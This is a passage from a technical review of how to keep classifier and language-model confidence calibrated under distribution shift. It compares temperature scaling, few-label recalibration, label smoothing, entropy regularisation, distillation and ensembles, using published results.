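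Calibrators that used the photographs gave significantly better calibration under shift than those that didn't. After accounting for this difference, the researchers found no significant differences between the calibrators. Plain temperature scaling with texture photographs gave the most consistent results across the tasks and was at least as good as the energy method, which was designed for shifted data. The photographs helped even with X-rays and tissue slides, which look nothing like them.

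In the earlier example, the model has a logit gap of 3 on all 1,000 held-out examples and gets 900 right. Suppose an engineer adds 100 texture photographs with the same gap. The best temperature for temperature scaling rises from 1.37 to 1.63, which lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.86. The model is then underconfident by 4 points on familiar data. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 80%, it is overconfident by 6 points instead of 10.

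Texture photographs can only raise the temperature, because their labels always push the fit towards more even probabilities. With plain temperature scaling, this lowers the model's confidence on every image, whether or not it has shifted, which helps when a shift would have made the model overconfident. In the example, the average gap between confidence and accuracy narrows only if more than half of the inputs have shifted, although a user who worries more about overconfidence than underconfidence might choose this method even when fewer have.

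Roschewitz and colleagues also found that methods that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on familiar data in five of the eight tasks, including chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The worsening was especially evident in ECE and was most pronounced for the calibrators that used texture photographs.

Combining density-aware calibration with several other methods gave mixed results. It considerably improved calibration on mammograms from new scanners, worsened it for some calibrators on tissue slides, and had little effect on many of the other tasks. Gains on artificially corrupted images therefore didn't reliably carry over to natural shifts.

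#### Pretrained models and ensembles

The conclusions were the same for models fine-tuned from foundation models. Texture photographs again improved calibration under shift, and plain temperature scaling using these photographs gave the best average calibration across familiar and shifted data on six of the eight tasks.

For pretrained models like CLIP, *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports consistent gains on four natural variants of ImageNet. Its method changes how developers adapt the model to a task rather than correcting a finished classifier.

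The exception was ensembles that averaged the probabilities of three models. Roschewitz and colleagues found that using texture photographs often made these ensembles' calibration worse on shifted data, and even more so on familiar data. A likely reason is that averaging already lowers confidence where the models disagree, so the further reduction from the photographs goes too far.

Applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while applying it to the averaged probabilities gave better calibration on familiar data. Scaling after averaging removes the underconfidence that averaging creates on familiar data, but that underconfidence gives some protection against shift. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, each recalibrated before averaging, had the best results overall. However, Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembles still had large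 calibration errors on satellite images with medium cloud cover.

### Using a few labels from the new source

Recalibrating with labels from the new source removes the need to guess what kind of shift has occurred. Afrin and Shihab included this option in their test of models used as judges.

| Correction | Information about the new task | ECE | Share of cases with a worse Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
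| None | None | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature scaling, one other task | None | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, seven other tasks together | None | 0.271 | 17% |
| Weighted Platt scaling | Unlabelled questions | 0.371 | 34% |
| Platt scaling and prior correction | Unlabelled scores | 0.439 | 49% |
| Platt scaling on the new task | 16 labels | 0.257 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling on the new task | 16 labels | 0.254 | 9% |

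Sixteen labels gave the best results, but the advantage over temperature scaling on seven other tasks was modest. The remaining ECE of 0.254 is partly an artefact of the small test sets, which had only 24 answers each. When the researchers repeated the test with answers from a different model, the 16-label temperature worsened the Brier score in only 5% of cases.

New labels mattered more for a stronger judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Platt scaling raised the average Brier score by 0.052 when fitted on another task. When fitted on 16 new labels, it lowered the score by 0.052 and caused no harm in any of the 56 cases. This result is only suggestive because it comes from one model.

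Sixteen labels won't be enough for every model. If a model is right 75% of the time, its accuracy measured on 16 examples has a standard error of 11 percentage points. That falls to 4 points with 100 examples and 2 points with 400. Sixteen labels can improve probabilities as poor as the judges', but a model that is overconfident by only 5 points probably needs hundreds of labels before fitting a new temperature reliably helps.

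Small samples are less useful for deciding whether to keep an old correction. Afrin and Shihab found a correlation of only 0.25 between the measured change in accuracy and the harm from Platt scaling, and only 0.09 with answers from the second model. They also derived a statistical test that rejects an old correction only when its calibration error must exceed a chosen limit. In simulations with a limit of 0.10, nearly all the corrections exceeded it, but the test detected none of them with 128 labels per task and only 13% with 1,024. The test is deliberately cautious, so a less strict one might detect more. A few labels are better used to fit a new temperature than to try to prove that the old one has failed.

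## Training small models to stay calibrated

Recalibration changes a finished model's probabilities. A developer who also controls training can soften the training labels, teach a small model to reproduce a larger one's probabilities, or train several small models and average them. Softer labels alone have brought a tiny text encoder's calibration error under shift below that of BERT-base, although the tiny encoder remained far less accurate. (ECE is in percentage points throughout this section.)

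### Softening the labels

Ordinary training gives the right class a target of 1 and every other class a target of 0, so a network can always lower its loss by becoming more confident in the right answer. Label smoothing moves a small share $\alpha$ of the target to the wrong classes. With $K$ classes, the target for class $k$ becomes

$$\tilde{y}_k = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{if } k \text{ is the right class} \\ \alpha/(K-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

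With $\alpha = 0.1$ and three classes, the targets are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The loss is now lowest, at 0.39, when the network gives the right class a probability of 0.90. Raising that probability to 0.999 increases the loss to 0.76.

Dan and Roth fine-tuned their encoders on SNLI with $\alpha = 0.1$ and tested them on MNLI.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary labels | Accuracy, smoothed labels | ECE, ordinary labels | ECE, smoothed labels |
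|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 47.7% | 56.6% | 19.64 | 3.65 |
| Mini | 56.6% | 61.8% | 15.61 | 6.17 |
| Small | 57.6% | 63.9% | 14.55 | 6.82 |
| Medium | 63.1% | 66.8% | 15.43 | 6.91 |
| ALBERT | 67.1% | 68.6% | 8.36 | 4.18 |
| BERT-base | 69.9% | 71.4% | 7.25 | 4.98 |

Smoothing removed 81% of the calibration error of Tiny, the 4-million-parameter model, while temperature scaling removed only 7%. For BERT-base, temperature scaling worked slightly better than smoothing, with an ECE of 4.06. When each model uses its better method, the two are about equally well calibrated.

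Tiny's improvement came partly from a 9-point rise in accuracy. If Tiny was overconfident at every confidence level before smoothing, its average confidence also fell by at least 7 points.

Tiny still gets 43% of the MNLI questions wrong, compared with 29% for BERT-base, so it isn't a substitute. In a cascade, its lower confidence would send more questions to the larger model, which would protect accuracy but save less compute. Dan and Roth don't report Brier scores for the smoothed models, so it is unclear whether the models' confidence became more useful for choosing which answers to accept.

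On the tweets, smoothing lowered Tiny's ECE from 8.89 to 5.07, but it lowered BERT-base's only from 7.59 to 7.06. After smoothing, all four smaller BERT models were better calibrated than BERT-base.

Desai and Durrett had already found that label smoothing gave BERT and RoBERTa a similar benefit under shift, but it worsened their calibration on in-domain data.

| Test data | BERT, ordinary | BERT, smoothed | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, smoothed |
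|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | | | | |
| SNLI | 2.54 | 7.12 | 1.93 | 6.38 |
| Quora | 2.71 | 6.33 | 2.33 | 6.11 |
| SWAG | 2.49 | 10.01 | 1.76 | 8.81 |
| **Shifted** | | | | |
| MNLI | 7.03 | 3.74 | 3.62 | 4.50 |
| Twitter | 8.51 | 6.30 | 9.55 | 8.91 |
| HellaSWAG | 12.62 | 5.73 | 11.93 | 2.14 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in five of the six shifted cases but more than doubled it in all six familiar ones. Temperature scaling raised the smoothed models' ECE further on every familiar dataset, which is puzzling, since a fitted temperature should correct simple underconfidence.

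Part of the benefit under shift looks like the cancellation seen earlier in underconfident image models. This would happen if smoothing made RoBERTa underconfident on familiar text. Between SWAG and HellaSWAG, the ordinary model's ECE rose by about 10 points. The same change would take the smoothed model from 9 points of underconfidence to about 1 point of overconfidence. Between SNLI and MNLI, the rise was less than 2 points, which would leave the smoothed model underconfident by almost 5. The measured ECEs, 2.14 on HellaSWAG and 4.50 on MNLI, are close to these predictions. On the tweets, the same reasoning predicts an error of about 1 point, but RoBERTa's ECE was 8.91.

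If cancellation is the main reason, the best amount of smoothing depends on the strength of the shift, as it did for EfficientNet.

### Rewarding uncertain predictions

Entropy regularisation changes the loss instead of the labels. The entropy of a prediction, $H(\pi) = -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same. The method subtracts a multiple of it from the usual loss, so the network gains something by spreading its probability:

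$$\text{loss} = -\log \pi_y - \beta H(\pi)$$

Roschewitz and colleagues trained networks with ordinary loss, with label smoothing, with entropy regularisation, with the two combined, and with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. They set $\beta$ to 0.1, and their label smoothing spread 0.05 of the target probability evenly over all classes, including the correct one. They kept these settings for every task because a developer wouldn't have the shifted data to tune them on.

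Among networks trained from random weights, the combination gave the best uncorrected calibration under shift. It had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On the two tasks with new subtypes of familiar classes, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Accuracy was similar for all the losses, so it doesn't explain this improvement, although it partly explains Tiny's.

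The losses differ in how much confidence they reward. For a training example with two classes, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the logit gap grows. With these settings, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 10 (a confidence of 0.99995) for entropy regularisation, 3.7 (0.975) for label smoothing and 3.3 (0.963) for the combination. Adding entropy regularisation to label smoothing lowers the gap only slightly, so the calculation doesn't explain why the combination was so much more consistent than smoothing alone.

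When Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned foundation models, the combination was also the best calibrated under shift on six of the eight tasks, though on three of those six it made calibration worse on familiar data. After recalibration, no loss consistently beat ordinary training. The combination's probabilities without recalibration also did not differ significantly in ECE from those of calibrators fitted with unrelated texture photographs. A developer who plans to recalibrate with such photographs therefore has little reason to change the loss as well.

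### Learning from a larger model's probabilities

Label smoothing treats every example as equally uncertain. Distillation instead trains the small model, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, assigns to each example. A photograph of a husky has the single label "dog", but a teacher might assign it probabilities of 0.70 for dog and 0.28 for wolf. These soft targets indicate that the photograph is hard to classify and that wolf is the most likely mistake.

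With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, the usual loss is

$$\text{loss} = a\,(-\log q_y) + b \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the two terms. The first term uses the true label $y$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. When computing the divergence, developers usually divide both models' logits by a temperature above 1, which gives unlikely classes more influence.

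A student that matched its teacher on every input would be just as well calibrated, but small students usually can't match it that closely. Suppose the teacher is the fine-grained model from the earlier example, but the student can't tell groups A and B apart. The student minimises the second term by giving every input the teacher's average confidence on the transfer data (the inputs used for distillation). It then becomes the coarse model, which is calibrated on that mix of A and B but not on other mixes.

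The student also needs the teacher's full set of probabilities. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that language models trained on the full distribution were calibrated, while those trained only on the teacher's top answer were not. If the teacher gives its answer a probability of 0.6, a student trained only on that answer learns to give it a probability near 1. Developers often train language models on one sampled answer per question. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) reports that this makes the student's answers less varied than they should be, and that averaging over several teacher answers reduces the noise.

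### Distillation as a form of recalibration

Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, used distillation to copy the calibration of a compute-intensive teacher into a single model. Their teacher averaged two RoBERTa models, each corrected with temperatures predicted for individual inputs. They trained on one dataset and tested on others for the same type of task, such as a different language-inference dataset.

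| Model | ECE, familiar task | ECE, other tasks | Brier score, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RoBERTa | 5.80 | 19.30 | 0.290 |
| One RoBERTa with temperature scaling | 4.39 | 16.35 | 0.275 |
| Average of two | 6.10 | 16.61 | 0.276 |
| Teacher | 4.51 | 15.39 | 0.267 |
| Student | 5.66 | 17.17 | 0.281 |
| Student, teacher's temperature tuned | 4.93 | 15.52 | 0.272 |

For the last row, the researchers chose the teacher's temperature to give the best calibrated targets and did not apply a temperature to the student. The student was almost as well calibrated as the teacher under shift and took no more compute to run than one RoBERTa. But its ECE of 15.5 is still large, and temperature scaling on a single model reached 16.35 with far less training.

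A second experiment tested whether calibration passes from teacher to student. The researchers varied the teacher's temperature, which changes its calibration but leaves its accuracy almost unchanged. The students' calibration generally changed in the same direction, on both the familiar task and the shifted ones.

Students kept a median of 111% of the improvement that temperature scaling gave the teacher, but only 41% of the improvement from averaging, across several measures of calibration under shift. This is probably because temperature scaling softens the targets on the transfer data, where the student can learn from it, while averaging helps most on unfamiliar inputs where the models disagree, and the transfer data contain few of those.

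The student was as large as each of the teacher's two members, so the study doesn't show how much of this calibration a much smaller student would keep.

### Passing on the teacher's errors

A badly calibrated teacher usually produces a badly calibrated student. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) showed this on CIFAR-100 in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*. When the teacher had an ECE of 11.2, a small student network had an ECE of 11.1. Dividing the teacher's logits by 1.5 before distillation lowered the teacher's ECE to 3.0 and the student's to 3.6, and the student became slightly more accurate. For a second pair of networks, the same correction lowered the teacher's ECE from 9.3 to 2.9 and the student's from 16.9 to 8.7, so a well-calibrated teacher helps but doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated student.

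In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) distilled four pretrained image models into a MobileNet with fewer than 3 million parameters. They trained the student with mixup, which blends pairs of images. The table shows ECE on ordinary test images.

| Teacher | CIFAR-100, teacher | CIFAR-100, student | ImageNet, teacher | ImageNet, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
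| ViT-Base | 1.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 2.9 | 3.6 | 15.2 | 19.4 |

On CIFAR-100, the students copied the direction of the error as well. ConvNeXt-Tiny was underconfident and so was its student, while ResNet-152 and its student were both overconfident. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny's student was more accurate than its teacher but even worse calibrated. (Comparisons with the undistilled MobileNet are less reliable. Its reported ECE on ImageNet is smaller than the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, which is impossible.)

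The same thing happens when the teacher is a language model. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher answered algebra questions with 74.5% average confidence and 44.7% accuracy, and its student had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. A second student learned instead from the probabilities of a small classifier trained on the teacher's internal activations. The classifier was nearly calibrated, and this student's confidence and accuracy differed by only 6 points.

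A calibrated teacher can also leave a student miscalibrated if the teacher has information that the student lacks. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) analyses teachers that receive extra evidence during training, such as a worked solution. If the teacher is right 95% of the time with the solution, and the student is right 60% of the time without it, copying the teacher's confidence makes the student overconfident by 35 percentage points.

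### Students on shifted data

Recent studies provide much less evidence about shift. Medina and colleagues tested their students on corrupted CIFAR-100 images but reported only accuracy. Under the heaviest fog, the student of ConvNeXt-Large was 65% accurate, compared with 47% for a MobileNet trained without a teacher. Under the strongest pixelation, the student was 18% accurate and the MobileNet 19%. Losing less accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence, but the students' calibration on these images is unknown without their confidence scores.

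*Trust the uncertain teacher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes its distilled BERT students as better calibrated under shift, but its shift test uses texts from classes the students never learned, so it measures whether confidence can separate familiar texts from unfamiliar ones. On familiar banking questions, students trained with three existing methods averaged 75% to 86% confidence in their wrong answers, while those trained with the new method averaged 28%. Lower confidence in wrong answers is useful, but a method that lowered confidence in every answer would get the same result.

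Tabular data, such as patient records, have the same gap in evidence. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) distilled large models into small ones on 153 datasets. Decision-tree students had ECEs within about 1 point of their teacher's on average, while small neural networks tended to be 2 to 4 points worse. Every test set came from the same source as its training data.

Calibration is likely to transfer less well under shift, because the loss compares student and teacher only on the transfer data. On other inputs, the student extrapolates in its own way and may give a confidence of 0.95 where the teacher would give 0.60. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a further problem in multi-step tasks. The student's early mistakes lead it into situations that the teacher seldom met, and a confidence estimate fitted to the teacher is too high wherever the teacher would succeed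 and the student fails. Training the student on its own attempts might reduce this problem, but none of the work that the paper reviews tests the effect on calibration.

The second term of the distillation loss needs no true labels, so a developer can add unlabelled inputs from a new hospital or camera to the transfer data. The student can then learn the teacher's confidence on those inputs, including any errors in it.

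### Averaging several small models

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models and doesn't need a larger teacher. Suppose three models classify a clear photograph and each gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, so their average is also 0.9. On a foggy photograph, two still give "dog" 0.9, but the third gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. The average for "dog" falls to 0.63, although each model is as confident in its top choice as before.

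This holds for any number of models. If model $m$ gives class $k$ the probability $\pi_k^{(m)}$, then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k \pi_k^{(m)}$$

An ensemble that averages its members' predicted probabilities is never more confident than its members are on average. The two confidences are equal only when every member gives its highest probability to the same class. Separately trained models tend to agree near the training data, which constrain them all, and to disagree more elsewhere. Averaging therefore lowers confidence most on the inputs where a single model is likely to be overconfident. It can't help when every member makes the same mistake, for example because they all rely on the same spurious colour.

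Ovadia and colleagues had found that ensembles performed well on corrupted images. Roschewitz and colleagues tested ensembles on natural shifts, averaging the outputs of random sets of three models they had already trained. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever recalibration method the researchers used, and the improvement was larger in the Brier score, which also reflects accuracy.

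As described in the previous section, scaling each member before averaging worked better under shift than scaling the ensemble afterwards. This was true in every task, but on familiar data, scaling afterwards was better in five of them. Suppose three calibrated members have 90% average confidence and 90% accuracy on familiar data, while their ensemble has 87% confidence and 92% accuracy. Scaling the ensemble raises its confidence to 92%, which matches its accuracy on familiar data. But if a shift had already made the ensemble slightly overconfident, the same correction would make it more overconfident.

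Without recalibration, ensembles whose members were trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation were much better calibrated under shift on all eight tasks. But on five of the tasks, they had a higher ECE on familiar data.

Averaging did not make up for a lack of pretraining. Ensembles of models trained from random weights still had much higher calibration errors than ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models. The models trained from random weights included both large and compact networks, so the result isn't specific to small models.

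### Several small models or one large one

An ensemble of $N$ equally sized models takes $N$ times as much compute per input as one member, which can still be less than a single large model takes. Five Tiny encoders have about 20 million parameters in total, less than a fifth of BERT-base's 110 million. The five can also run in parallel on suitable hardware, so the user need not wait longer for an answer.

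Accuracy is the harder problem. With smoothed labels, Tiny was 15 points less accurate than BERT-base on MNLI, and an ensemble of small models would have to close that gap to replace BERT-base. None of these studies compares such an ensemble with a single large pretrained model on the same shifted data and with equal inference compute. The case for an ensemble is strongest when a single small model is already almost accurate enough.

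Distilling the ensemble into one small model brings the compute per input back down to that of a single model. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal estimate that training takes about $N + 1$ times as much compute as training a single model, plus a little for temperature scaling. That is one more training run than the ensemble needs, and it saves $N - 1$ model runs on every input. If training one model takes as much compute as running it on 10 million inputs, distilling an ensemble of five saves compute overall after 2.5 million inputs. However, the distilled model loses some of the ensemble's protection under shift.
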